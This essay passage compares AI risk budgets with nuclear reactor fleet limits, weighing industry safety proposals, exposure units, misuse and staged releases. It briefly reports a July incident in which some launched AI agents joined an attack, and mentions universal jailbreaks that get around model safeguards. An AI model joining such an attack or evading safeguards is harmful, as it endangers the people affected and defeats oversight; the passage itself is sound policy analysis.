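A risk budget for AI could follow the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 approach and divide one limit among all developers. The limit might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year for the whole industry. Eight developers with equal shares would get 1 in 8,000 each, and if a ninth entered the market, the other eight would have to become safer to keep the total within the limit. The same conflict between old and new owners makes a national cap on reactor accidents hard to divide.

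AI companies would have trouble even getting as far as that dispute. A budget needs a risk estimate from each developer that the others can check, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI admits it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. GovAI's point about incentives would apply more strongly, because a company that reported a low risk would be allowed to grow more, leaving less room for its rivals. In the five-model example of misuse, there is no obvious way to tell how much of the budget each company has used.

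The main proposals of late 2026 therefore call for common standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. If every company has to meet the same standard, a cautious one no longer falls behind its competitors because of its caution. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea partly to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted shared measures of progress and of how well people can monitor the models.

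OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, as a measure of progress. Perplexity is low when a model is good at predicting the next word of a text, and OpenAI describes it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Companies could calculate it in the same way if they agreed on the text. But it measures ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Similarly, a reactor's thermal power indicates how much harm an accident could do, but not how often accidents happen.

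*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits come closer to a fleet rule than anything in the nuclear goals, because they restrict how fast the risk can grow. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. It also recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

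A common standard still works like a per-reactor limit. The risks of the deployments that meet it add up, whether there are 30 or 300. OpenAI's two principles limit what a model may be capable of and when a developer may proceed, but not how many developers may proceed at once.

Amodei's deeper objection, which also bears on budgets, is that AI development is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is true, but analysts can estimate a frequency even when the risk can change. New equipment halved the estimated frequency of double accidents at the NRC's reference plant, and analysts could show the improvement because they had estimates from before and after.

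Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards highly capable AI to lead by example on safety, that this induces other companies to race too, and that the safety standard it hopes to spread is still far too low. If all AI deployments are treated as a fleet, a company may lower the risk of each of its own deployments and still raise the fleet's total risk by drawing in more competitors.

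### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Nuclear analysts agree to measure exposure in reactor-years. AI has no equivalent unit, and the attack rate in the July incident depends heavily on which unit is used. At most a few percent of the agents launched joined the attack. The rate per test of that kind would be one attack in a small, unpublished number of tests. The rate per public deployment was zero, because the main model was never released. A rate per task would favour a developer whose agents perform millions of trivial tasks, and a rate per model would not reflect whether ten people or a billion use it.

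Whichever unit is chosen, there is no accepted failure rate to multiply by the number of units, and operating experience is not going to provide one soon. If the 30 invented deployments ran for a year without a catastrophe, the average rate would be below about 10 percent per deployment per year, with 95 percent confidence. Confirming the 1 in 1,000 limit would take the same 30 deployments 100 years without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models long before that. A risk assessment built from smaller failures, as a PRA is built from failures of pumps and valves, would require knowing how those failures combine, and nobody had listed the behaviour of the 700 agents as a possible accident sequence.

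Deliberate misuse is a second difference. French regulators exclude malicious acts from their limit for new reactors, and a PRA treats earthquakes and broken pipes as events that happen at some average rate regardless of the defences. An attacker studies the defences first, so improving one company's safeguards may send the attacker to another company. The risk from misuse therefore depends heavily on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

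A successful method also works on every copy of a model immediately. In explaining a 2025 change to its policy, Anthropic said that a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. In the terms of the NRC's method, such a jailbreak would be an event that affects every unit on the site, and no unit would have an independent defence.

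AI deployments are also growing faster than reactor fleets. The world had almost the same number of reactors in 2024 as twenty years earlier. If the 30 deployments doubled every year, with the risk of each unchanged at 1 in 1,000, there would be 960 after five years, and the expected number of catastrophes would rise from one every 33 years to nearly one a year. Any limit derived from a forecast of the fleet would go out of date even faster than the one from 1973. Anthropic seems to have drawn a related conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company accepted in a roadmap of 19 October that rules against releasing dangerous models may need an addition that deals with the speed of research.

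The biggest advantage AI has over reactors here is that developers can often update their models quickly. EDF had to inspect and repair its cracked French reactors plant by plant, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version everywhere within hours. The fleet formula assumes a constant accident frequency, so it would overstate the risk from a flaw that the developer finds quickly. However, a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because other people hold copies.

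The same ability lets a developer break every copy at once. No reactor owner could install an untested part in 57 reactors in one afternoon, but a new version of a model may reach all its users that fast, with any flaw the tests missed. A staged release limits the damage. In the earlier example, the rare flaw would spoil 10,000 tasks in a year. If the developer took a month to notice it, a full release would cause more than 800 failures, while a release that first covered 1 percent of the tasks would cause about eight. This method works for flaws that appear early and often, but gives little protection against a flaw that appears only in unusual situations.
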